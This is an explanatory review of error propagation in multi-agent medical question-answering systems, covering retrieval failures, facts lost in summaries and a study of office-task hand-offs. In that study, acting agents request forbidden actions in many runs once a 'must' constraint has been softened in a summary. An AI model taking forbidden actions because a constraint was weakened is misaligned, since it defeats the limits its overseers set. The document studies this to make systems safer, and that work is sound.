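# How errors pass between agents in multi-agent medical question answering

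## How an orchestrated medical question-answering system works

A multi-agent medical question-answering system divides the work of answering a question among several language models. One searches the literature, another drafts an answer, and a third may check the draft. Researchers have built such systems for licensing-exam questions, patients' queries and decision support in hospitals. These systems are subject to the errors of their individual models, and they add new errors because facts can be lost or changed when one model passes information to the next.

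A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* that this lets one trained model perform many tasks from instructions alone, without retraining for each. When answering a question, the model can use only the information stored in its parameters during training and the text it is given. If that text omits a patient's kidney function, the model cannot determine it from general medical knowledge.

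An *agent* is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools such as a search engine. Other parts of the system use its output. The *orchestrator* determines which agent acts next and what information that agent receives. It can be ordinary code that runs the same steps in the same order every time, or a language model. In *MedOrch* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a reasoning model works through a case and writes a special marker whenever it needs a web search, a database query or an image analysis. Software then extracts the query and relevant context from the model's reasoning, sends them to the right agent and inserts the result into the reasoning. The image agent works from that extract, which may contain much less than the whole case. A *hand-off* is any such transfer of a message, a summary or stored state from one agent to the next.

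*Retrieval-augmented generation* is the usual way to give a model facts it may lack. The system searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model writes its answer. When different agents share this work, a *retrieval agent* does the search and a *reasoning agent* uses the question and evidence to propose an answer. A *verification agent* judges whether that answer is correct, supported and safe.

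A *hallucination* is a statement that a model presents as fact without support, such as an invented trial or a symptom that appears nowhere in the patient's notes. Some vendors use the word more narrowly. Freyer and colleagues report that TypeSafe, which sells a model for multiple-choice decisions, advertises it as free from hallucinations but means only that its output always fits the required format, which a wrong answer can also do. Freyer and colleagues also describe models that leave relevant information out of clinical documents. A search for hallucinations will not find these omissions because they contain no false statements.

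### What the usual tests ask

Developers mostly test medical question-answering systems with exam questions. MedQA takes its questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each gives a short account of one patient, followed by a question about diagnosis or management with four options. The English test set has 1,273 questions. In PubMedQA, the system reads the abstract of a published study and answers the study's research question with yes, no or maybe.

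Current models do well on both MedQA and PubMedQA without help from other agents. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran fourteen models in September 2026. Scores ranged from 67.5% to 94.7% on MedQA, where Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first, and from 74.8% to 81.6% on PubMedQA, where Qwen 3.7 Plus led. In October 2026, the best of fifteen model configurations that Freyer and colleagues tested reached 96.86% on MedQA. The *single-model baseline*, the score of the same model answering the same questions alone, is already high, so a team of agents has little room to improve on it.

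These scores depend a good deal on the multiple-choice format. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options and had the models answer in their own words, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the grader, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Patients and clinicians do not usually supply four options. An exam question also contains nearly every fact needed to answer it, so no agent has to retrieve a laboratory value from a record and pass it intact to another agent. MedQA therefore barely tests hand-offs, at least when every agent gets the full question.

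Not every question is complete. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 of the MedQA questions that may be missing a picture. Other test sets include images in the task. EHRXQA, which He and colleagues used, has questions about chest X-rays, about tables of patient data, and about both together. In 2025, their system correctly answered 54.47% of the questions that needed both.

### One system from question to answer

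*A Multi-Agent Framework for Medical AI* (Nourmohammadi, Hossain and colleagues, February 2026) describes a system with most of the usual parts. Its orchestrator manages the order of processing, handles failures and saves each result to a time-stamped file. The other parts exchange the following.

| Part | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent (a PubMed search) | The user's question, used directly as the search terms | Up to three article identifiers, numbered as references, or a notice that it found none |
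| Reasoning agent (fine-tuned LLaMA) | The question, plus evidence if there is any | A step-by-step analysis that ends in an answer |
| Uncertainty scoring | The answer and several repeat versions of it | Scores for consistency and predictability |
| Bias checks | The answer | A flag for listed terms or an emotional tone |
| Refinement agent (DeepSeek R1) | An answer with low confidence or a bias flag, plus references | A rewritten answer |
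| Human reviewer (optional) | Answers that remain uncertain or carry high risk | Feedback, which the refinement agent works into the text |

PubMed is the US government's index of biomedical literature. The search returns a list of identifiers, or catalogue numbers, and Nourmohammadi and colleagues describe no step that fetches the corresponding abstracts. It is hard to see how the reasoning agent could weigh the evidence with only these identifiers. If the search fails altogether, the system uses an answer from the model alone.

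It is also unclear when the references arrive. The workflow diagram puts the search before the reasoning, the overview has the two run at the same time, and the account of refinement has LLaMA write an answer before the search begins. The order matters a lot for tracing errors because, in the last arrangement, only the refinement agent could use the evidence to change the answer.

The reasoning agent is called the "Clinical Reasoning Validator", but it proposes answers and does not check those of other agents. It is given the question and any available evidence, and is told to analyse both, identify the key medical concepts and form a structured response. The refinement agent is the closest to a verification agent, but its task is to rewrite the answer by adjusting phrasing, adding evidence and making it consistent with validated medical knowledge. It does not return a verdict that the orchestrator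 could act on.

That leaves the uncertainty scores to decide which answers get a second look. The system computes one by Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network while the model writes, repeats this several times and compares the resulting answers. The comparison uses cosine similarity,

$$S_{\cos}(A,B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent two texts. Similar texts score close to 1. On a logged question about early signs of Alzheimer's disease, five answers had an average pairwise similarity of 0.95, which the authors took as a sign of high confidence. (They define $A$ as the question and $B$ as the answer, which would measure relevance and not agreement among answers. Presumably this is a slip in the write-up.)

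The other score is perplexity, which a separate small model, OPT-1.3B, computes from the answer's wording:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{P(w_i)}\right)^{1/N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of words and $P(w_i)$ is the probability that the scoring model assigned to the $i$-th word. A perplexity of 4 means that each word was, on average, about as hard to guess as a pick from four equally likely words. The system can flag answers whose perplexity is above a threshold, and the authors suggest 10. Answers with evidence attached had a perplexity of 4.13, lower than that of the base answers, for which the authors give no figure.

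The two scores measure how steady and how predictable an answer's wording is. They don't check the answer against the patient or the literature, so a wrong answer in standard clinical prose can do well on both. If the input lacks a fact, all five repeat answers lack it too and will tend to be wrong together. A wrong answer that scores well would probably reach the human reviewer only if something else marked it as high risk. Answers that pass verification go into a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts that the system keeps for later use, so an undetected error could in principle return as input.

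### Where the 87% comes from

Nourmohammadi and colleagues report 87% accuracy on medical queries, but the figure is hard to interpret. They attribute it to the complete system in their results, and to the reasoning agent alone in their description of that agent and in their conclusion. They do not state how many questions they asked, what counted as a correct answer or who graded the answers. The relevance score of 0.80 they report with it is similarly unclear, because the same score appears in their logs for one LLaMA answer to the Alzheimer's question. They compare their 87% with the exam results of Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model, but they list testing on MedQA and PubMedQA as future work, so the two figures come from different tests.

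Their better-documented measurements are of the individual models. They fine-tuned and tested each one on MedQuAD, a collection of more than 20,000 question-and-answer pairs from US National Institutes of Health websites, and scored the output by its overlap with the reference answers. On ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.53 and LLaMA 0.18. In the finished system, LLaMA does the reasoning and DeepSeek R1 polishes the result. Word overlap is a weak guide to correctness, because "safe in kidney disease" and "not safe in kidney disease" share all but one word. The researchers write that such metrics do not fully capture diagnostic accuracy or the quality of reasoning.

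The authors did not test the messages between the agents. They did not put a misleading article into the retrieval output to see whether the reasoning agent would follow it, or check whether refinement preserved the doses and conditions in a draft. They say they lacked the computing resources to evaluate the whole pipeline on large test sets and that this still has to be done. The only specific mistake in their error analysis was confusing "myasthenic crisis" (sudden severe weakness of the breathing muscles) with "myocardial crisis", which is the kind of mistake a single model makes by itself.

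### A router and a panel

Other systems connect their agents differently, so an error can reach the final answer by different routes. Di Marino, Dioguardi and colleagues (2025) built SOLVE-Med for questions from Italian medical forums. Its router, a small classifier (DistilBERT), scores each question against ten medical fields and picks the specialists to consult. Each specialist is a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model fine-tuned on its own field. A larger model, Gemma 2 9B, then merges the specialists' replies into one answer. The authors call this last model the orchestrator, although it performs the *synthesis step* and the router chooses which specialists to consult.

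Di Marino and colleagues tested the router separately. When it picked three specialists per question, the correct field was among them 88.7% of the time, but only 29.6% of all the specialists it picked matched the question's label. Each question has only one label, so the second figure could not have exceeded one in three, and some of the extra specialists may well have been useful. They deliberately tuned the router to miss as few relevant specialists as possible, even if it picked extra ones, because the merging model would filter out wrong or irrelevant replies.

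Whether it does so is unknown. Di Marino and colleagues scored the complete system by text similarity on 100 forum questions. The three-specialist version scored 0.301 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.255 for Gemma 2 9B alone, a modest gain in shared words. These scores don't measure how often a wrong reply from, say, a urology model ended up in the merged answer to a neurology question.

In a panel, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote. Nananukul and Kejriwal tried the simplest version, a majority vote without discussion, in which the highest-scoring member breaks ties. Discussion lets members correct each other, but it also increases the number of hand-offs. If five agents each read the other four's answers, one round involves twenty messages, whereas a chain of five agents involves four. After such a round, the votes are no longer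 independent, so five matching votes are weaker evidence than five matching answers given separately.

### Why designers divide the work

Single models score above 90% on MedQA, so the case for using several agents has to rest on something other than exam scores. One reason is specialisation. A chest X-ray needs different software from a database of laboratory results, and He and colleagues wanted to add such tools without rebuilding the rest of the system. Di Marino and colleagues had the more practical motive of keeping patient data out of a commercial cloud service, which is possible because small specialist models can run on local hardware.

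Designers also want steps that someone can inspect. A model that returns only a diagnosis gives a clinician nothing to check it against. In MedOrch, the clinician can see a log of each request, each tool's result and the reasoning that followed. The log helps only if somebody reads it, and readers notice a wrong statement more easily than a missing fact.

A checker might also catch the first agent's errors, much as a pharmacist catches a doctor's prescribing errors. Freyer and colleagues caution that the checker can make errors too, and that every check adds time and cost. In the system of Nourmohammadi and colleagues, a LLaMA answer alone took 26 seconds on average, and the full pipeline without human review took 36.5 seconds. To catch missing information, a checker needs a source of its own, as a pharmacist has when looking up a patient's kidney function. A verification agent that receives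 only the same summary as the reasoning agent can find a mistake in the reasoning, but it can't detect what the summary left out.

### Component faults and hand-off faults

A *component fault* is an error that an agent makes when tested alone on correct input. A *hand-off fault* appears only when the agents are connected, though each may pass its own test. The following invented case shows the difference.

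An 81-year-old woman has cystitis, a bladder infection. Her record includes an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) of 28 millilitres per minute. The eGFR measures how well the kidneys filter blood, and 28 is low. Someone asks the system which antibiotic she should take.

1. An intake agent summarises the record: woman aged 81, three days of burning and frequent urination, no fever, no drug allergies. The summary omits the eGFR.
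2. The retrieval agent searches for the treatment of cystitis in a woman of that age and returns a guideline that names nitrofurantoin as a first choice.
3. The reasoning agent recommends nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for three days.
4. The verification agent compares the recommendation with the guideline and confirms that the drug, the dose and the length of treatment match.

The recommendation is wrong for this patient. The real guideline from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for the health service in England, lists nitrofurantoin at that dose as a first choice only if the eGFR is 45 or more. The US label, RemedyRepack's *Macrobid (Nitrofurantoin Capsules, USP)(monohydrate/macrocrystals)* (2026), is stricter. It rules the drug out when creatinine clearance is under 60 ml per minute, because the body then clears the drug poorly and the risk of toxicity rises. Creatinine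 clearance, a different measure of kidney function, does not convert exactly to eGFR, but a patient with an eGFR of 28 is very unlikely to have a clearance above 60.

The UK once used the same limit, an eGFR of 60. A safety notice, *Nitrofurantoin now contraindicated in most patients with an estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2014), lowered it to 45 and allowed a cautious short course between 30 and 44 for some resistant infections. The woman's eGFR of 28 is too low even for that exception. According to the notice, nitrofurantoin works in the bladder because the kidneys secrete it into the urine, so in a patient with failing kidneys, such as this woman, it may treat the infection less well and cause more side effects.

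Yet each agent did its own task on the input it had. Every statement in the intake summary was true, and the guideline was genuine and fit the search. The summary mentioned no kidney problem, so the reasoning agent treated the patient as having none, and nitrofurantoin is a standard choice for such a patient. The verification agent checked whether the answer matched the treatment in the guideline, and it did. The eGFR was in the record, but no agent after intake received it.

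The same example would show a component fault if the summary included the eGFR of 28, the retrieved passage included the limit of 45, and the reasoning agent still recommended nitrofurantoin. A developer could find that error by testing the reasoning agent alone.

The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. NICE prints the kidney condition right beside the drug's name, so a strict examiner could fault the reasoning agent for not noticing the missing value and asking for it. The same examiner could fault the intake agent for leaving kidney function out of any summary of an 81-year-old who may need a drug. By that standard, the invented case contains two component faults. It contains none under the more usual tests of whether the summary is accurate and whether the answer follows from the evidence supplied, and someone can then find the error only by comparing the final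 answer with the original record.

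## Retrieval: missing, irrelevant and misread evidence

In the cystitis case, the search returned a genuine guideline, but the query left out the patient's kidney function. Retrieval can also fail in other ways, because a system has to turn the question into a query, rank the passages in its collection, choose which ones to rely on and pass them to the reasoning agent. An error at any of these steps can look like evidence to that agent.

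### From question to passages

The simplest way to search for evidence is to use the question itself as the query. Huang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *SEMA-RAG*, describe a MedQA question on which this fails. A man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on his chest X-ray. Pneumonia that starts in hospital tends to have different causes from pneumonia that starts at home. A single search returned passages about pneumonia caught outside hospital. The model, DeepSeek-V3.1, followed these passages and chose the most common cause of that type of pneumonia, even though it had the full question, including "hospital day 7".

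Huang and colleagues' own system divides the work among three agents that run on the same model. An interpreter lists the medical terms and constraints in the question, such as the day of onset. An explorer searches for evidence and writes further queries if it judges the evidence insufficient. An arbiter weighs the results and answers. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the full system scored 89.95% on MedQA. It scored 85.47% when the raw question replaced the interpreter's query, and 83.58% when the explorer could search only once. The model alone scored 77.53%. These tests measured final accuracy, not what each query left out. The explorer decides when to stop searching, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can stop before the evidence is complete.

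Retrieval systems usually return the $k$ passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A passage can be close in topic without containing the fact needed for the answer. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the model used them in its answer.

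Searches of patient records fail differently. *ART* (2026) reports that on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks that includes looking up patients' results, some agents retrieved nothing or only part of the data. Others returned the wrong value, often because they had not asked the database to sort by date and so missed the latest result. In the cystitis case, a fault like this might produce an eGFR of 62 from three years ago. Without the date, the reasoning agent would have little reason to doubt it, because it would be a real result from the right patient.

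### Precision, miss rate and coverage

Kim and colleagues judged retrieval against *must-have statements*, the individual facts that an adequate answer needs. They counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one of these, fully or in part. For one query and its top $k$ passages,

$$\text{Precision@}k = \frac{\text{relevant passages in the top } k}{k},$$

$$\text{Coverage@}k = \frac{\text{must-have statements that the top } k \text{ support}}{\text{all must-have statements}}.$$

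They averaged both over all queries. Miss@$k$ is the share of queries for which none of the top $k$ passages is relevant.

Suppose an answer about the woman with cystitis needs four statements: the usual first-choice drug, its dose, a warning that it is unsuitable at an eGFR of 28, and an alternative. The search returns four passages. Two name the usual drug but add nothing else useful, and two are about children. Precision@4 is 50% (2/4), but Coverage@4 is 25% (1/4) because both relevant passages support the same statement. If a second query returns nothing relevant, average Precision@4 falls to 25%, average Coverage@4 falls to 12.5%, and Miss@4 is 50%. All must-have statements count equally, so none of these figures would show that the warning about kidney function was among those missing.

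### What the experts found

Kim and colleagues tested retrieval in single models, without other agents. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024, answered 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 answers. With retrieval, a model received the top 16 passages from PubMed articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows made 80,482 judgements of the passages, citations and answers. The figures here come from the paper's 2026 revision.

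Only 21.8% of the top 16 retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none were. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. Coverage was 27.8% for exam-style questions and 53.6% for patients' questions. The facts that separate one diagnosis from another are often hard to find by similarity search because they do not resemble the wording of the case.

The models then chose poorly from the retrieved passages. Of the passages they cited, 41.3% of GPT-4o's and 43.0% of Llama's were relevant. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama cited 27.4%. No retrieved passage matched 11.1% of GPT-4o's references or 34.5% of Llama's. The researchers searched for a sample of these unmatched references and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

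Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share of GPT-4o's answers in which every checked statement was factual fell from 68% to 62%, a net loss of twelve answers in 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The experts agreed only moderately about what was factual (0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the small differences are uncertain. In one error, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited used that dose but did not examine which doses were safe.

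The most important result for hand-offs is about omissions. Kim and colleagues grouped the must-have statements by what had happened to the supporting evidence, then compared how fully each model's two answers included them.

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
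| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

When the search missed the evidence for a fact, or the model did not cite it, the model was more likely to leave the fact out, even though it had often supplied the same fact without retrieval. Part of the difference between the first two rows may come from the sorting, since an answer that contains a fact is more likely to cite a source for it. The last row avoids this problem because the search happened before the model wrote anything. In that row, the loss is 7.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for GPT-4o.

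Kim and colleagues did not test why this happens. One plausible reason is that a model given a set of passages bases its answer on them instead of on what it learned in training. A reasoning agent that receives evidence from a retrieval agent could well drop facts in the same way. This inference is drawn from single models and may be weaker for newer ones.

### A repair that helps weaker models more

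Kim and colleagues then tried separate fixes for the search and the choice of passages. To improve the search, they had the model answer the question without retrieval and used that answer, with its reasoning, as the query. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgements. This filter checked the top 256 passages and discarded those it classified as containing no supporting evidence. If it discarded all of them, the model answered without retrieved passages.

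They tested the result on 2,374 new questions from five medical test sets. These are mean accuracies for five of the nine models:

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

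The repair beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the new query alone added 4.8 points over no retrieval, the filter alone added 3.9, and the two together added 6.6. But the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did no better with repaired retrieval than with none. The pattern was the same on 1,278 cases from the JAMA medical journals, where ordinary retrieval cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4% and the repair raised it to 84.4%.

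Strong models have probably learned most of what these collections contain, so the passages add little and can still mislead. The models may still need retrieval in practice, because questions about a patient's latest blood test or a guideline that changed last month are rare in the test sets.

Many retrieval errors remained after the repair. In 27 of the JAMA cases, experts checked the passages Llama-3.1-8B cited and found that 36.3% were still irrelevant. The number of cases with no relevant passage in the top eight rose from five to six. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection, but the model's first guess was parvovirus. The search was based on that guess and found no evidence for the right diagnosis. In a multi-agent system, a reasoning agent's mistake could enter the retrieval agent's query in the same way, and the retrieval agent could then return citations for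 the mistaken answer.

### One evidence report for 34 models

In radiology, researchers have tested retrieval that involves several agents. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, built the workflow, which handles text-only multiple-choice questions:

1. Mistral Large reduces the question to a line of keywords.
2. A supervisor plans a report with one section for each answer option and gives each option to a research module.
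3. Each module searches Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed radiology reference site, and rewords its query if it finds too little.
4. GPT-4o-mini writes up the evidence for and against each option, and the supervisor assembles the report.
5. The answering model receives the report together with the original question.

A radiologist counted retrieved material as relevant only if none of it was incorrect or off-topic. The material met this standard for 48 of 104 questions, and for 48 of 65 board-style questions in a second set. Across 25 models, mean accuracy on the 104 questions rose from 67% without retrieval to 75% with the report. On the 48 of these with relevant material, it rose from 68% to 81%, which implies a gain of only about four points on the other 56.

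Even with relevant material, the models got roughly one question in five wrong. Wind and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, though many look more like misreadings. Some models fell back on a familiar diagnostic pattern without checking it against the report, and others read each finding correctly but failed to combine them. The rate depended heavily on the model. o3 got 2% of all 104 questions wrong despite having relevant material, and the tiny Qwen 2.5-0.5B got 26% wrong in this way.

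In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) used the same workflow to test how 34 models answer when they all read the same report. Each model answered all 169 questions, first without a report and then with the shared report for each question. The agent that wrote the report saw only the keywords and answer options, so a finding missing from the keywords could not guide the search. The answering models still had the full question and could in principle make up for the missing finding.

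The report raised the median share of models that chose the most popular answer from 85% to 97%, and the mean share that answered correctly from 74% to 81%. Accuracy also rose for some strong models, from 82% to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 79% to 87% for GPT-5.2, but it fell from 88% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1. The lack of benefit that Kim and colleagues saw in their strongest models may therefore depend on the kind of search and the subject.

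Agreement increased around a correct answer on 95 questions and around a wrong one on 11. Yet the number of questions on which the most popular answer was correct reportedly fell from 153 to 149. That drop is hard to trust because some of the published entries contradict each other. One question is listed with a wrong majority answer even though 31 of the 34 models got it right, and its majority share is listed as 6%, although the most popular of five options must have at least 20%.

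Individual questions provide better evidence of shared errors. On one question, the number of correct models fell from 15 to 6 once they had the report. Farajiamiri and colleagues also looked for questions where at least 80% of the models chose the same answer and fewer than 40% were correct. They found one without retrieval and three with it, including the same one. On that question, the share of models choosing the same wrong answer fell from 94% to 82% when they had the report.

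The researchers examined two of the three cases and did not blame false evidence in the report for either. In the first, a biopsy result in the question led the models to choose the wrong lesion. In the second, a patient with bone cancer collapsed after surgery with blocked lung arteries, and most models chose an ordinary blood clot over the correct answer, fragments of tumour. Models can share errors after reading the same report, but this study gives only weak evidence that the report causes them. The models never saw one another's answers, so the study does not show the effect of discussion.

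### Searching after the first attempt

A search at the start happens before it is clear which facts will matter. In *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026), a reasoning agent attempted the question first. A critic then looked for a gap in the reasoning, one agent turned the gap into a query, and another condensed the retrieved passages into a short brief. The researchers added this last agent because raw passages had distracted the reasoning agent in early trials.

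With GPT-4o-mini on 862 hard questions, accuracy was 23.4% without retrieval and 23.7% with a search at the start. It rose to 24.4% when the search came after the first attempt, and to 26.3% when the query could also draw on the critic's diagnosis. The differences are small, and some of the gain may come from the extra model calls, which the researchers did not control for.

In one of the paper's cases, accurate evidence misled the system. A patient has lost feeling along the outer forearm after heavy lifting, and the question asks which movement will be weak. In one run, an early search returned facts about the radial nerve that would have passed a fact-check, and the system wrongly answered wrist extension. In the other run, the critic questioned the radial nerve, and a new search led to the musculocutaneous nerve and the right answer, elbow flexion.

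Riccio and colleagues also tested the later search in a panel of two specialist agents, where it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 20.3% to 26.3%. When the panel could recruit more specialists, who read the same brief, accuracy fell to 23.0%. They attribute the drop to the recruits adopting the brief's framing, so that the majority vote counted the same evidence several times. That would be a form of *false consensus*, agreement without independent checks of the evidence, but they did not measure how correlated the votes were.

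They then withheld the brief from the recruits and had them advise the moderator without joining the main discussion. GPT-4.1-mini scored 37.0% this way, compared with 33.9% when the recruits shared the brief and 36.0% with no recruits. GPT-4o-mini scored 23.9%, still below its score without recruits. The redesign changed both what the recruits read and how they took part, so GPT-4.1-mini's improvement can't be attributed to independent evidence alone.

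## Information lost or altered between agents

Agents rarely pass on everything they have read. They send a summary, a plan, a list of specialists to consult or just an answer, and the next agent usually cannot see the information it was based on. The eGFR missing from the summary in the cystitis case was an invented example, but researchers have documented real losses of this kind.

### A summary without the allergy

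*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the health company Verily that compares what patients tell a coaching chatbot with their medical records. A patient might stop taking a drug that the record lists as active, or mention a symptom that the record lacks. Two GPT-4o agents look for such discrepancies. An extraction agent reads each patient message and updates a store of short notes, called memories. A reconciliation agent compares every new or changed memory with a summary of the record. It does not receive the conversation, because the designers wanted each memory to make sense without it.

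In one test conversation, a patient had noticed peanut butter protein bars and wrote, "I'm not allergic to anything major, so it should be fine." The patient's record listed an active peanut allergy. The extraction agent stored a memory that the patient was considering a snack, like a protein bar, for energy during walks. The memory left out the peanut butter and the denial of allergies. The reconciliation agent classified it as a routine snack preference, which was reasonable given the text it received.

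The extraction agent's instructions help explain the omission. The agent is supposed to create a separate memory for each stable fact or significant event. For an evolving state, such as a step goal and the barriers to meeting it, it is supposed to keep a single memory and rewrite it as things change. It is also supposed to record trends instead of individual data points. These rules work well for step counts, but they make the agent more likely to fold a passing clinical remark into a broader note about habits. None of the example categories of stable facts is clinical, and the description of the medication category mentions only over-the-counter drugs and supplements. In another case, the agent merged a statement about taking a medicine into a lifestyle memory and dropped the drug's name.

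To measure how extraction errors affect detection, Pugh and colleagues inserted 243 synthetic conversations, each with a planned discrepancy, among 432 real coaching sessions from 26 patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the synthetic conversations and, in a separate step, a set of reference memories. The reconciliation agent detected 84.4% of the discrepancies when it worked from the reference memories and 70.8% when it worked from the extraction agent's. With the extraction agent's memories, it missed 39 discrepancies it had detected from the reference memories and detected six it had missed, because the extraction agent's wording happened to trigger a flag. Ten of the lost detections were among the 83 discrepancies marked as safety-critical, and in each case the extraction agent had failed to capture the relevant detail. In the six scenarios involving a recorded allergy, detections fell from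 six to four.

A model, not a clinician, classified which discrepancies were safety-critical. The reference memories are summaries, so 84.4% is not the rate for an agent that reads the full conversation, which the researchers did not test. A detection counted if the agent flagged anything in the session. Under a stricter rule, which also required the agent to cite at least one of the right entries in the record, the rate still fell by almost as much, from 76.5% to 62.6%.

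The extraction agent would pass a test for hallucinations but fail one for omissions, so whether this is a component fault or a hand-off fault depends on the test. A model judge gave the agent's memories 4.8 out of 5 for faithfulness, meaning they contained almost nothing invented. But they fully captured only about a quarter of the reference events and missed 30% entirely. Some of the partial matches were intentional, since the system is meant to replace old step goals.

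When the newer GPT-5.4 filled both roles, faithfulness rose to a perfect 5.0, but detection fell to 73.3% with the reference memories and 56.4% with the extracted ones. Pugh and colleagues attribute the lower rates to a more cautious model that flags fewer possible discrepancies. That explains the drop with reference memories better than the drop with extracted ones, because the gap between the two rates also grew, from 13.6 to 16.9 points.

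### A requirement that becomes advice

A message can also keep a fact but weaken the recommendation based on it. Suppose a reviewing agent in the cystitis case writes, "Do not prescribe nitrofurantoin until kidney function is known," and the next agent receives, "Kidney function not available, consider checking." The second version still mentions the missing test but omits the instruction to wait for the result before prescribing.

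Sun, Wang and colleagues measured this kind of change in August 2026 in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. Their study is non-medical and uses synthetic office tasks, such as sharing a restricted document or exporting customer data. In each task, an unmet condition forbids an action. One model call reviews the full task and identifies the condition, another writes the hand-off, and a third chooses an action after seeing the hand-off and the goal but not the full policy. The reviewer identified the condition correctly in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, so any loss came afterwards.

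The researchers describe a constraint by four parts,

$$z = (s, q, o, f),$$

where $s$ is the instruction to stop, $q$ is the condition still to be met, $o$ is whoever can settle it, and $f$ is a safe alternative in the meantime. A contraindication fits the same pattern. For nitrofurantoin, the parts would be "do not prescribe", the unknown kidney function, the clinician who can order the test, and another antibiotic.

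In the control runs, the hand-off carried the constraint forward unchanged. In the other runs, the model wrote the hand-off under conditions that might weaken the constraint. A constraint counted as deactivated if the hand-off weakened it or left out parts needed to act on it. Each condition had 72 or 120 runs.

| How the hand-off treated the constraint | Constraint deactivated | Forbidden action requested |
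|---|---|---|
| Passed it on unchanged (control) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summarised it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0.0% |

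These rates do not measure how often constraints weaken in ordinary use, because most of the conditions deliberately put pressure on the constraint. The acting agent was also told to treat the hand-off as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it from acting, so it could follow its instructions and go ahead once "must" had become "maybe".

A smaller experiment, with 48 runs per condition, comes closer to everyday summarising. A light, one-step summary deactivated the constraint in 25% of runs and led to no forbidden actions. A two-step summary, which the researchers call a normal hand-off, deactivated it in every run and led to a forbidden action in 54.2% of runs. The steps were simulated, and the procedures differed in format as well as length.

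To check that the hand-offs were responsible, Sun and colleagues replayed 64 of them, most with deactivated constraints, through each of two versions of the acting agent. The agents requested the forbidden action in 85.2% of these runs, but in none when all four parts of the constraint were restored. In a related comparison with newly written hand-offs, adding only the stop label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition cut them to 73.4%. Mentioning the missing approval made little difference unless the message also made clear that it blocked the action.

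An instruction to check for visible authorisation before acting also reduced forbidden actions, from 85.2% to 1.6%, but it did not change the hand-offs. A developer who checked only the final action would have approved a system whose records could still mislead the next agent to read them.

The deactivation rate varied widely between models. Across all conditions, including controls, it was 70.4% for DS-V4-Pro without extended reasoning and 16.2% for Qwen3.5-397B. In a smaller set of 68 runs per model, it was 2.9% (two runs) for GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning and 17.6% (twelve runs) with it. These small counts are weak evidence that extended reasoning raises the rate, but they give no sign that it lowers it.

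### A safety review in place of the case file

Developers can also lose information by connecting agents wrongly. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give an example from a system built by their employer, TietAI, whose agents run on Google's Gemini models. An intake agent gathers evidence with fourteen medical tools and writes a case file. A router then picks a reasoning agent for the specialty, a synthesis agent writes the answer, and a verification agent checks it. In May 2026, the system scored 0.627 out of 1 on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases from clinicians' conversations with chatbots. GPT-5.4 graded each answer against weighted criteria.

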